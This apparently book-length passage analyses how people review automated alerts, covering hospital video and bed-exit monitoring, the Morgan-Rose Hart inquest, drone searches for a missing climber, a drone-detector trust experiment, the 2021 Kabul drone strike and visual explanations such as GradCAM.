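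A reviewer who looks at thousands of law-abiding drivers in a row will also miss some offences, so the sample should include test pictures of known offences to measure how many. The department could also sample more of the pictures that scored just below the threshold, where missed offences are probably most common, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates the total.

The drawback is that the state would have to keep some pictures of people it has no reason to suspect. The regulations on deleting such pictures might have to be amended to allow that. But the sampler needs to see only a hand and a seatbelt, so the camera could crop out the face and number plate before saving anything. The department could then delete the cropped picture as soon as someone had checked it.

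## Patient monitoring in hospitals

In a hospital, checking a video alert can harm a patient even if the reviewer makes no mistake. An unsteady patient can get out of bed and fall within half a minute, so a nurse who checks the screen first may arrive too late. The screen may also show the patient undressed, on a commode or in tears.

Hospitals use video to monitor patients in three main ways.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Patients per person | Cost of a false alert | Cost of a miss |
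|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | A technician who watches live video | Usually 6 to 15 | A few words over a loudspeaker, or a nurse's wasted walk | A fall that nobody tried to stop |
| Software that detects patients getting up or falling | Usually the ward's nurses | No fixed number; one Korean ward has 38 beds on a single dashboard | A wasted walk, and perhaps a woken patient | A fall, or a longer wait on the floor |
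| Monitoring of breathing and movement on mental health wards | The ward's staff | No fixed number; about 11 patients a night on each of two English dementia wards | An unnecessary visit to someone's bedroom or bathroom | Injury or death |

### Technicians who watch many patients

Hospitals have traditionally put a sitter, a member of staff who watches one patient, beside the bed of anyone very likely to fall. Remote observation replaces the sitter with a technician, who watches several rooms at once and can speak to the patients. *Watching without walls* (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026) reviews 25 studies of these "electronic sitters". Twenty-one of the studies were American, and in 17 of the 25, people did all the detecting without software.

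When a patient starts to get up, the technician asks him to wait. If he doesn't, she calls his nurse, and if that fails she raises an alarm. At one hospital, technicians responded in 3.5 seconds on average, much faster than a nurse could walk to the room. The technician doesn't need to be sure the patient is getting up before she speaks, because it does little harm to speak to a patient who is only reaching for his glasses.

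The technician is an operator rather than a reviewer, so she can notice dangers that no software would flag. But like other operators, she may miss more when she has more pictures to watch. In the prison-camera experiment described earlier, viewers missed far more on sixteen monitors than on nine, and a technician with 15 patients has nearly sixteen pictures to watch.

In the studies that found significant reductions in falls, the reductions ranged from 25% to 79%. Only four of the ten studies that counted injuries found a significant reduction in injuries. Most of the studies compared falls before and after hospitals installed cameras, which can make monitoring look more effective than it is. A hospital is more likely to buy cameras after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. At least five of the studies had authors or sponsors with financial ties to the vendor.

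*Implementation of a Continuous Video Monitoring Program to Decrease Inpatient Falls* describes one such comparison at a 137-bed hospital in Connecticut, where a single technician per shift watched the high-risk patients. According to Harerimana and Mchunu, falls dropped by 25% compared with the previous 20 months, but injuries didn't change significantly. The pandemic began partway through the earlier period, so the two periods differed in more than the use of cameras.

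Only two of the 25 studies had a comparison group over the same period. One compared two hospitals that introduced remote monitoring with eleven that didn't, and found significantly fewer falls with monitoring, mainly among high-risk patients. This is better evidence, but hospitals that choose to introduce monitoring may also be trying harder to prevent falls in other ways.

In several programmes, most falls involved patients nobody was watching. One rehabilitation hospital could monitor only 15 of its 115 beds. In another health system, 90% of the patients who fell without staff beside them had qualified for a camera but didn't have one.

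Remote observation could be worthwhile even if it prevented no falls, because one technician can replace several sitters. An earlier review that Harerimana and Mchunu cite found moderately good evidence that video monitoring reduces the use of sitters, while falls decrease or stay the same. But the technicians cost money too, and one programme with 12 patients per technician needed the equivalent of 51.6 full-time staff.

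### Bed alarms and the number of falls

Researchers have tested a simpler device, the bed alarm, much more rigorously. It is usually a pressure pad that sounds an alarm or pages a nurse when the patient gets up. Like the video systems, it can prevent a fall only if somebody arrives in time.

In 2012, Shorr and colleagues published a cluster-randomised trial of bed alarms with 27,672 patients in 16 nursing units of an American hospital. Eight units, chosen at random, received training and technical support to encourage staff to use the alarms. Staff in these units used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days, compared with fewer than two in the other eight units. Over 18 months, the change in fall rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, partly because alarm use was low even in the units that encouraged it.

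Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or stop their use of mobilisation alarms, and also randomised when each ward made the change. Before the trial, hospital managers and clinicians agreed that alarms would have to prevent at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days to justify the staff time they took and the sleep they disrupted. The wards had about ten falls per 1,000 bed-days.

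Reducing alarm use narrowly met this standard. The best estimate was 0.22 extra falls per 1,000 bed-days, and the upper limit of the plausible range was just under two. Stopping alarm use altogether had a best estimate of 0.90 extra falls and an upper limit of 3.68, so the trial couldn't rule out a harmful increase. Many wards also failed to follow their instructions. Those that were supposed to stop had no alarms in only 29 of 45 monthly checks. Patients on these wards did report that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

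*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 randomised trials. Wards with alarms had 7% fewer falls, but the plausible range ran from 17% fewer to 4% more. Falls with injuries were no less frequent on these wards. The best estimate is that alarms prevent about two falls a year on a full 30-bed ward. Three of the reviewers, Haines, Pu and Shorr, had also worked on some of the trials, but no reviewer rated the quality of their own work.

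Encouraging nurses to use more alarms doesn't reliably reduce falls, partly because nurses can take too long to respond. Pu and colleagues cite an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who weren't already in the room took 65 seconds on average to respond. If a patient falls 30 seconds after an alert, a nurse who arrives after 65 seconds is too late to prevent it. Extra alerts may even slow responses, since a nurse can't be in two rooms at once.

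### When accurate detection doesn't prevent falls

Cameras could do better than pressure pads if they gave an earlier warning. Harerimana and Mchunu describe Ocuvera, a system that uses depth cameras to predict when a patient is about to leave bed. It detected 97% to 98% of bed exits and typically gave 28 seconds of warning. At first, 56% to 59% of its alerts were correct, and later more than 70% were.

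With alerts this reliable, the nurse should usually go straight to the room. Under the rule given earlier, review was a waste when half the alerts were real and each delay was harmful. Here, ten seconds of looking at a screen would use up over a third of the 28-second warning. In a Malaysian stroke unit with a different system, staff typically responded in 21 seconds. The warning is useful at that speed, but not at the 65 seconds nurses took to respond to bed alarms.

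A correct bed-exit alert means that the patient was getting up, not that he was about to fall. Hospitals have about three to five falls per 1,000 patient-days. If each patient gets out of bed five times a day, those 1,000 patient-days include 5,000 exits, so at most about one exit in a thousand leads to a fall. Monitored patients fall more often than average, but a nurse who responds to the alerts will still find nearly all of them fine, and she may stop hurrying.

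A count of unattended bed exits can also be misleading. With Ocuvera, unattended exits fell by 89% at sites with mobile cameras but rose by 649% at sites with fixed ones. The researchers thought the fixed cameras had recorded low-risk patients getting up safely.

Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI*, tested software from the company LookDeep Health in 11 American hospitals. The software analyses one frame per second, finds the people, beds and chairs, and labels each person as a patient, a staff member or someone else. If the only person it detects is a patient, it classifies the patient as alone. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and equals 1 for perfect results. On 10,000 test images, the software scored 0.98 for recognizing patients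 and 0.92 for identifying whether they were alone.

Another test covered whole days and used an older version of the software. People watched 54 days of blurred video of ten patients who had fallen and noted when each patient was alone. The software's results matched their notes about 82% of the time, so it was wrong for roughly 11 minutes in every hour.

These results could help a hospital plan its staffing, but they don't show that the system prevents falls. Gabriel and colleagues didn't compare falls before and after its installation, or measure how nurses responded to its alerts. These researchers all work or used to work for LookDeep Health.

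*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares falls in a South Korean cancer ward where eight shared rooms have ceiling cameras. When a patient is sitting or lying on the floor, squatting or bending over, the software sends an alert to the nurses' station and enlarges the picture of that room. A nurse looks at the picture and decides whether to go.

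In a laboratory test, the software had detected 99.7% of images of falls, but the results didn't include how often it raised false alerts. On the ward, Lee and colleagues matched 3,002 admissions from before the system was introduced with 3,002 from after. There were 20 falls before and 17 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they adjusted for the patients' weight and risk of falling, the odds of a fall were 48% higher with the system, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. A study would need roughly 600 falls in total to confirm a reduction of about a fifth, and this one had 37.

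Even if this detector worked perfectly, it might not prevent many falls, because it detects patients lying on the floor, who have usually already fallen. The alert could still bring help sooner, which matters for someone who has hit his head and can't reach the call button. Lee and colleagues recommend training such systems to detect risky behaviour before a fall.

Most studies of video alarms have found larger benefits than this, but few of them used random assignment. Haines and colleagues found that in studies whose researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, falls were unusually rare in the last few months of data. Some teams may have waited for good results and then stopped counting. The alarms could instead have been becoming more effective, but the registered trials showed no such improvement. A large randomised trial of video alerts could still find a benefit, particularly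 if the alerts gave nurses more warning than a pressure pad does.

### Oxevision on mental health wards

On mental health wards, staff also have to prevent patients from harming themselves, and may check on them every hour or watch them constantly. Many wards in England use Oxevision, a system from Oxehealth, which renamed both itself and the product LIO in 2025. *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (2022) describes the system's infrared-sensitive camera, which hospitals install in the patient's room. The software can measure vital signs such as breathing and alerts staff to certain events, including a long stay in the bathroom.

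These systems let a nurse confirm at night that a patient is breathing without opening the door and waking him. According to the *Brief guide* that the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, wrote for its inspectors, such systems have been widespread since at least 2018. In *NHS caught using invasive surveillance tech on mental health wards*, Cocker (2025) counted at least 20 NHS trusts (the organisations that run public hospitals) using Oxevision in October 2025.

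There is some evidence that video monitoring reduces harm from falls. In a study of two English dementia wards that Harerimana and Mchunu include in their review, falls that caused moderate harm dropped from 7.0 to 1.2 a year, and emergency hospital admissions fell by 68%. But the study had no comparison group, and results from dementia wards may not apply well to younger patients who harm themselves. Harerimana and Mchunu also cite a review that found only weak evidence for surveillance in mental health care.

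### The alert that somebody reset

Morgan-Rose Hart was an autistic 18-year-old detained on a mental health ward in Harlow, Essex. On 6 July 2022, staff found her unresponsive on her bathroom floor after she had harmed herself, and she died six days later. In *Morgan-Rose Hart*, the coroner, Hayes (2023), sets out what the inquest heard.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:06 | A member of staff physically checks on Hart for the last time. |
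| 15:31 | Somebody resets the Oxevision alert for her bathroom. |
| 16:20 | Staff find her. |
| 16:27 | Paramedics arrive. |

Oxevision raised an alert if a patient spent more than three minutes in the bathroom, and staff were then required to check on the patient in person, but nobody checked on Hart. Staff also tried several times to take her vital signs through the system, which couldn't measure them and showed that she was in the bathroom. Staff falsified some of the observations in the ward's records for that afternoon. The jury concluded that Hart died by misadventure and that neglect contributed to her death.

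The trust never established who reset the alert. Staff borrowed each other's security passes, and someone the trust couldn't identify had a visitor's pass that opened the nursing office.

In Harlow, somebody cancelled a real alert and nobody came, whereas police went to Kenwood High School even though reviewers had cancelled a false alert. *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an account by the barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, notes that the bathroom in the Harlow case was a blind spot, so better pictures or more careful viewing would not have helped. Staff needed to go to the bathroom door to make a useful check, but they could clear the alert without doing so.

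A hospital could put the reset button beside that door. The software could also require each person to use their own login and repeat the alert every three minutes while the patient stayed in the bathroom. With repeated alerts, staff would have received another 16 between 15:31 and the time they found Hart.

But most people take more than three minutes to shower. If 18 patients each had three visits a day that went over the limit, staff would get 54 alerts a day, nearly all false, even without repeat alerts. Alarm fatigue would be a serious danger. A ward could use the three-minute limit only for high-risk patients and give the others longer, but this relies on staff judging the risk correctly. During Hart's three weeks on the ward, staff reduced her observations from constant to hourly.

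Hayes was also concerned that some staff may have been using Oxevision instead of face-to-face observations. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), which sets out national recommendations from nurse directors, calls such systems "assistive tools". The *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, an NHS trust in the north of England, similarly says that the systems don't replace contact with patients or the visible presence of staff.

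A written policy may not be enough when a busy nurse can do part of the job from the office. Talking to a patient can show that she is upset, which her breathing rate won't. The jury found that staff had made few attempts to engage with Hart, and that she felt they didn't have time for her.

### What the reviewer sees

A camera in a bedroom records patients at their most private. This can harm a patient even if the reviewer never misuses the pictures, because she may not want a stranger to see her undressed. Campaigners quoted in *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* say that monitoring can retraumatise people who fear surveillance or abuse. The article also reports that some patients chose to sleep in the bathroom or corridor instead of their bedrooms. If they did this to avoid the camera, the monitoring made it harder for staff to see that they were safe.

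The earlier cost rule can include this harm by raising R, the cost of a review, far above a few seconds of staff time, and by adding a cost for footage that staff watch without an alert. A hospital can reduce both costs, but each method has drawbacks.

Blurring lets the reviewer see a patient's position without much detail. The Korean ward blurs its live pictures, and blurs them further when staff close the curtains for a procedure. Ocuvera shows only a silhouette. Either kind of image may show whether a patient is on the floor, but a nurse who needs to know whether the patient is bleeding or holding something dangerous will have to go to the room. Blurring only the face protects a patient's identity but does little for the privacy of someone who is undressed.

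The software may need less visual detail than people expect. Gabriel and colleagues found that blurring faces changed the F1 score of their latest version by only 0.02. But they blurred faces only for training and testing, and the live system uses unblurred pictures. They didn't test whether blurring makes human reviewers less accurate.

Showing video only after an alert reduces how much staff see. A nurse who watches 15 seconds of video for each of ten alerts a day sees two and a half minutes of the patient's day, while technicians who monitor video continuously can watch all 24 hours. But alerts often come when the patient is getting up to use the toilet or is in distress, times when he may least want to be watched. He also can't tell when somebody is looking. Staff lose the chance to notice a danger the software has missed.

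Consent lets patients decide whether to be monitored, although it doesn't change what the reviewer sees. Patients on the Korean ward consent in writing when they are admitted, after staff explain that there are no cameras in the bathrooms, no sound recording and no video kept for more than a day. Patients have a real choice only if they can refuse and still get equally good care elsewhere. In a five-bed room, the hospital can keep a patient who refuses off camera only by moving him or switching off the camera for everyone.

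Consent is even harder to establish on a locked ward. A detained patient can't leave, may be too unwell to understand the system at first, and may worry that refusing will count against her. Her signature on the day of admission is therefore weak evidence that she agrees. Staff would have to ask again as she recovers and be able to switch the camera off if she says no.

Patients don't always have more privacy without a camera. A sitter sees everything the camera does, and a nurse who opens the door every hour at night may wake the patient each time. Some patients might well prefer a blurred picture that staff see only after an alert. Hospitals could ask them, but Harerimana and Mchunu found that studies of electronic sitters rarely recorded what patients or families thought.

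### NHS England's guidance and the response to it

NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, published on 7 February 2025, sets out eight principles meant to guide all NHS-funded services. Clinicians are expected to consider whether a technology is the most appropriate, effective and least restrictive way of caring for a particular patient. By that standard, a ward would need a reason to monitor each patient beyond the fact that every bedroom has a camera.

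Clinicians have generally welcomed the technology, with conditions. Lade Smith, then president of the Royal College of Psychiatrists, praised the potential of digital tools when the principles came out. HTN's *NHS England publishes eight principles for using digital technologies for mental health* (2025) also quotes her warning that some services had not followed such principles, and that this had damaged longer-term confidence in digital care. In the hospital studies that Harerimana and Mchunu reviewed, staff opinion varied widely. In one survey, 97% rated a portable video monitor positively, while in another only 13% thought video was as effective as a sitter.

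Campaigners object more fundamentally. Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* describes the cameras as blanket, 24-hour surveillance without ongoing informed consent or individual risk assessments. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), which supports the letter, called the new principles "vague and disappointing" because they call for trusts to use the technology legally and ethically but don't oblige them to. Rethink Mental Illness's *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) took a middle position in an update the day after the principles appeared. The charity wants trusts to pause their use of Oxevision until they can show that they follow the principles in practice.

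Campaigners have also criticised the system at the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into at least 2,000 deaths of people under the care of mental health services. They said that staff had relied too much on the technology and that many patients found it "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising", according to Briefly's *Concerns over monitoring system used by mental health trusts*. It is unclear from these accounts how common such experiences are, but patients may object to the cameras even where incidents have fallen.

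Rethink's condition is reasonable, and a trust could test much of it from its own records. Managers could use the system's logs to see how often staff opened the video without an alert. They could also check whether staff make the in-person checks by comparing the times of resets with corridor footage from outside the patients' rooms. Investigators in Harlow made the same kind of comparison with the observation records, but only after Hart had died.

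## Drone footage in search and rescue and in war

Rescue teams and armed forces both use drones to look for people, and both have begun to use software to search the footage. Rescuers who mistake a red rock for a helmet lose some time on a closer look, but a strike team that mistakes a man's luggage for a bomb may kill him. Rescuers should therefore follow up alerts that are too weak to justify a strike.

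### Searching a mountain by colour and shape

Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old climber, disappeared in September 2024 on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps. Data from his phone pointed to the north face, which was too dangerous to search on foot. After months of searching, Italy's mountain rescue service, CNSAS, sent up drones with high-definition cameras, according to Advnture's *The future of mountain rescue?*

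ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that the drones took 2,600 pictures of 183 hectares in five hours on 29 July 2025. Software checked the pictures in one afternoon and flagged a cluster of red pixels, which turned out to be Ivaldo's helmet, still on his head. According to the climbing page *Гора Монвизо*, a search team had confirmed the find by 31 July.

According to Fox News, the drones flew about 50 metres above the ground, and the software used colour and shape to highlight objects that didn't match their surroundings. Colour screening identifies the normal colours in a picture, such as the grey of rock and the white of snow, and marks any patch that differs greatly from them. It can find a helmet or a rucksack when the rest of the body is hidden, because it doesn't have to recognize a person. But it will also mark litter, flowers and old climbing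 rope, and it may miss someone in a grey jacket. Shape screening uses a detector trained on pictures of people, which may find the person in the grey jacket but miss them if only an arm is showing.

The target can be tiny. If each pixel covered two centimetres of ground and each picture had 12 million pixels, a helmet 25 centimetres across would fill only about 120 of them, or one in 100,000. A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 2,600 pictures would need almost 22 hours and might still miss the helmet.

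### Why rescuers can accept many false alerts

If the software flags one picture in 20, a reviewer would have 130 to check, which takes about an hour at 30 seconds each. A stricter threshold that flagged only 13 would save most of that hour, but few rescuers would accept it if it cut the chance of detecting the climber from 90% to 70%. Under the earlier cost rule, an alert is worth checking even when it is very unlikely to be real, because a check takes 30 seconds and missing the climber could be fatal.

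The team can also add a second reviewer, provided it follows up anything either reviewer finds interesting. If each reviewer would recognize the helmet 80% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, at least one would recognize it 96% of the time. If both had to agree, the figure would fall to 64%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both reviewers see the same few pixels.

False alerts can be dangerous when somebody has to check them in person. The north face of Monviso has hanging glaciers, and a team that climbs there to check what turns out to be a red rock risks its members' lives. Before sending a team, it makes sense to enlarge the picture, compare it with others of the same spot, and fly a drone back for a closer view.

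A search that finds nothing can also mislead rescuers. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that the climber is on the north face, and that the software and reviewers together would find him there 80% of the time. If they find nothing, there is still a 32% chance that he is there. A team that treats the face as cleared might send its helicopters elsewhere while he is still alive there.

That calculation needs a measured catch rate, which the Monviso search can't provide. The search shows that the method can work, but when the software misses a body, a search may end without anyone learning that the body was in the pictures. Ivaldo also wore a red helmet on grey rock, which is close to ideal for detection. Rescue services could get better evidence by leaving dummies in different clothes on a mountainside and comparing how many are found by people alone, by software alone and by both together.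 This test is worth running because people in the sonar image experiments described earlier did little better with a detector than without one.

### Military drones and a busy reviewer

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to use computer vision to pick out objects such as people and vehicles in drone video, because there was far more footage than analysts could watch. The software can find a truck, but the picture alone often doesn't show who is driving it or why. An analyst has to work that out, and a mistake can lead to an attack on the wrong people.

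Analysts and drone crews often have other work to do while they check footage. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) tested how 130 people, with an average age of about 23, used an imperfect threat detector while doing two tasks at once. In each of 100 ten-second trials, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle near the centre of the screen and reported whether any of four drone photographs contained a person, who counted as a threat. A recorded voice gave the detector's result, "Danger" or "Clear".

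Participants could see only one task at a time, and switching tasks took half a second, so they could either trust the verdict and keep steering or look at the photographs and let the circle drift. In each trial, they could earn up to ten points for steering and five for detection, with fewer points for slow reports of a threat.

Chung and Yang assigned participants to one of five reliability levels between 62% and 70%. At all five, the detector caught 80% of the threats and raised a false alarm on 40% of the empty sets of photographs. Its reliability changed only because threats were more common at some levels than at others. These are the lowest, middle and highest:

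| Overall reliability | Trials with a threat, of 100 | "Danger" verdicts that were correct | "Clear" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 18% | 96% |
| 66% | 30 | 46% | 88% |
| 70% | 50 | 67% | 75% |

At 62%, it would have been sensible to accept "Clear" and check every "Danger". At 70%, the two verdicts deserved similar doubt.

After every trial, participants learned whether the detector had been right and rated how much they trusted it. Chung and Yang sorted them into three groups by these ratings. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust gradually as the detector succeeded or failed. "Disbelievers" hardly trusted it, and "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down.

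| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Followed the detector without looking | 42% of trials | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% of trials | 78% | 54% |
| Steering score, of 1,000 | 695 | 562 | 712 |
| Detection score, of 500 | 387 | 402 | 375 |

The largest group accepted the verdict without looking in about four in ten trials, although the detector was wrong about a third of the time. Some of this was probably reasonable, because the figure includes trials in which people did nothing after a "Clear" that was very likely correct. Chung and Yang didn't report the two verdicts separately, so it is unknown how often people acted on a "Danger" they hadn't checked.

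The disbelievers checked much more often, which lowered their steering scores by about 130 points. Their detection scores were not significantly higher than anyone else's. Chung and Yang think they were probably more accurate but lost points because looking at the photographs took time.

The scoring system made checking seem not worthwhile. In a real strike, killing the wrong person is far worse than letting a drone drift off course. But an organisation that also judges its analysts on a second task gives them the same incentive to skip the check. It could remove that task whenever an alert might lead to an attack.

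Chung and Yang also used seven personal characteristics, including neuroticism and extraversion, to predict which group someone belonged to. Their model was right 70% of the time, but guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker would have done about as well overall, since 70% of all participants were. The model was better at identifying disbelievers and oscillators, but it was tested on only about 26 people. An employer would do better to test how applicants check alerts than to measure traits such as neuroticism.

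These participants only had to notice a person, and they learned immediately whether they were right. A drone analyst may easily see a man with a box but struggle to tell what is in it.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for Nutrition & Education International, an aid organisation based in California.

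Three days after an airport bombing killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, American forces leaving Afghanistan expected another attack. They had intelligence reports that ISIS-K, the Afghan affiliate of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla. U.S. Central Command (2021) said at a briefing that as many as six Reaper drones were watching a suspected ISIS-K compound that morning when a white Corolla stopped there. A strike cell, the team that controls a drone strike, followed the car for about eight hours.

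No automated detector is known to have caused the error. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the mistaken assessment mainly to how people interpreted the intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants. The case is relevant because a military that adopts detectors would rely on people like these to check the alerts. The report of a white Corolla also worked much like an alert, since it gave them a description to look for and a warning that the car was dangerous.

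*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation to describe the strike cell's reasoning. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) describes about 25 minutes of the drones' footage. Together with Central Command's timeline, these accounts show how the strike cell misread one ordinary event after another.

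| Time | What the cameras showed | What the military thought | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | The men in the car collect a bag from a house | Explosives from an ISIS-K compound | A laptop from the home of Ahmadi's boss |
| Through the day | The car makes many stops on an "erratic route" | A driver avoiding surveillance | Ahmadi taking colleagues to and from work |
| 2:00 to 3:47 pm | Several men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water |
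| 4:51 pm | Someone shuts a gate behind the car | An accomplice at a staging site | Someone at the family's home |
| 4:53 pm | A fireball spreads after the missile hits | A bomb in the car | A propane tank |

### How ordinary events came to look like proof

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret or remember information in a way that supports what one already believes. Once the analysts believed the driver was a bomber, they took men's careful handling of a package as evidence that it contained explosives. But people also carry laptops and full water containers carefully. An event supports a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false.

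Suppose the strike cell had begun with a 10% chance that the driver was a bomber. If it then treated each of five events as twice as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker, the chance would rise to 78%. After ten such events, it would be 99%. If the events were equally likely for a bomber and an aid worker, the chance should have stayed at 10%. Longer surveillance can therefore make a mistaken team more certain, because it gives the team more events to misread.

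General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, said that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the cell had compared what it saw with all available intelligence. Later in the same briefing, he blamed the lack of time to study the target's normal pattern of life. Both statements are partly true, since the cell had hours to reconsider the bag but about two minutes to study the courtyard where the missile would land.

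The first mistake was probably about the house. McKenzie still maintained in September 2021 that the compound was linked to ISIS-K, because rockets had been launched from there the next day. According to Khan, the launch site was about 200 metres away, and journalists identified the car that carried the rockets as a white Toyota. The intelligence may have been nearly right, but the analysts attached it to the wrong building and car. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, similarly thought that the intelligence was probably sound and that the error came in connecting it to "that house and that car," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of his press briefing.

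Reviewing the footage again would not have corrected this, because nothing in it showed whose house it was. As with a face match, the analysts needed information from another source. Journalists got it by talking to Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives. The strike cell could hardly have done that the same afternoon, but someone might have been able to check the address against a list of aid organisations and their staff.

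### The child in the courtyard

The strike cell reported two men at the scene, one in the car and one outside it. About two and a half minutes before the explosion, one drone's footage shows a blurry, shorter figure in white beside a taller one in black. A shudder in the other drone's picture suggests the missile was launched about 21 seconds before the explosion. If so, a viewer had a little over two minutes to see the shorter figure and stop the launch.

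The child would have been difficult to notice. The drones filmed from overhead, which hides people's height, and the camera with the better view into the courtyard produced grainy black-and-white pictures. Said accepted that a child was visible but emphasized that this was clear only to someone with time to study the video. The viewers were also focused on the car, and the experiment with the pirate showed how easily people miss someone when they are watching something else.

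According to Khan, the CIA had its own drone over the car, and its operators saw children, possibly inside the car, moments before the impact. The military documents mention a drone outside military control but not what its operators saw. The teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat, and a typed message is easy to miss in the last minute before a launch.

Analysts found signs of civilian deaths once they looked for them. Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team learned that the video showed possible civilian casualties. Analysts who had gone through the footage frame by frame concluded, two to three hours after the strike, that it had killed three children. They had more time, and the strike had changed the scene, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the live viewers. Confirmation bias continued higher up. Three days later, the chair of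 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, still called the strike "righteous".

### What the inspector general found

Said interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who were directly involved. He concluded that execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns together led to the deaths, and that nobody had broken the law. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved." He recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how teams check for civilians before they fire.

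Hina Shamsi, a lawyer for the victims' families, told Khan that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see and not reality." She blames individuals, while Said spreads the blame across the process. Said's account seems more useful for preventing another such strike, because a new team given the same tip and the same chat window could easily make the same mistake. But it is a less satisfactory answer for the families, who might reasonably ask why nobody was at fault in a failure that involved so many people.

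Said also limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities and warned against drawing conclusions about other drone operations. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues, however, that the case raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The record supports this argument, as Savage and colleagues report that military reviews of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria repeatedly found similar confirmation bias.

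In an earlier case, coalition aircraft attacked what they took to be Islamic State fighters near Dayr az Zawr, in Syria. The U.S. Department of Defense (2016) reported that the people hit were probably aligned with the Syrian government. They wore no recognizable uniforms, and the investigators blamed the mistake on confirmation bias, improper labelling and invalid assumptions. Coalition members on duty had also missed chances to notice contrary evidence and tell the people in charge. According to Air University's *US Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*, the attack stopped after a Russian official called a flight-safety hotline to say that the targets were Syrian forces.

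### Building a check that can disagree

In August 2022, the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on cognitive bias and a new system to reduce the risk of misidentifying targets. According to Khan, the Pentagon was still developing the policy in January 2023. Training may help, but people who know about confirmation bias can still think a laptop bag holds a bomb if they expect one.

A stronger measure would be to show some clips to an analyst who hasn't heard the suspicion. Asked what the men are loading into the car, she might say "containers" or "I can't tell". Her answer would be more independent than that of an analyst in the same room who already knows that the driver is supposed to be a bomber. Requiring two people to agree achieves much less when both have heard the same theory all day. Showing her the clips would take a few minutes, which the strike cell had when it saw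 the bag at 8:52 a.m.

Somebody else could watch only for civilians, with a voice line to the commander and the authority to stop the launch. Software might help. Errors by a detector that looks for any human figure near a target have much the same consequences as errors by one that searches a mountain for missing people, because a false alert usually causes a delay and a miss may lead to a child's death. The military could therefore set this detector's threshold low, even if it set a very high one for alerts that someone is a threat.

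The delay can also be dangerous if the threat is real. The strike cell feared that it would lose the car and that the car could reach the airport within moments. But one person interviewed for Central Command's investigation said new intelligence indicated, by the time Ahmadi reached home, that the attack would not come until the next day.

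## Do explanations help the reviewer decide?

Software can show a reviewer why it raised an alert, for example by colouring the pixels that most affected the score or by adding a sentence about what it detected. In experiments, explanations often make people more willing to accept the software's answer even when it is wrong. There is therefore little experimental support for developers' hope that explanations will help reviewers reject false alerts.

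### What software can show beside an alert

| What the reviewer sees | How the software produces it | Does it reflect how the detector decided? |
|---|---|---|
| A box | The detector outputs the corners of a rectangle along with its score | Yes, but it shows only where the object is |
| A confidence score | The detector's final number | Yes, but it gives no reason |
| A heatmap of influential pixels | Usually a calculation on the detector's internal values after it has decided | Partly |
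| Similar past cases | A search for stored pictures that the detector represents in a similar way | Usually not, though some detectors do decide by such comparisons |
| Measurements, such as how much someone has moved | Separate networks take the measurements and the detector combines them | Yes |
| A written reason | A language model writes it | Not necessarily |

GradCAM, a common way to make heatmaps, uses one of the last layers of a neural network, where the picture has been reduced to a set of coarse maps of where the network found certain patterns. GradCAM calculates how strongly each map affects the score, adds the maps together in those proportions and colours the picture to match. A red patch over a boy's hand would come from the detector's internal values, but it wouldn't show whether the detector reacted to a shiny bag or to the angle of the hand, which is what Omnilert and the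 investigators disagreed about at Kenwood.

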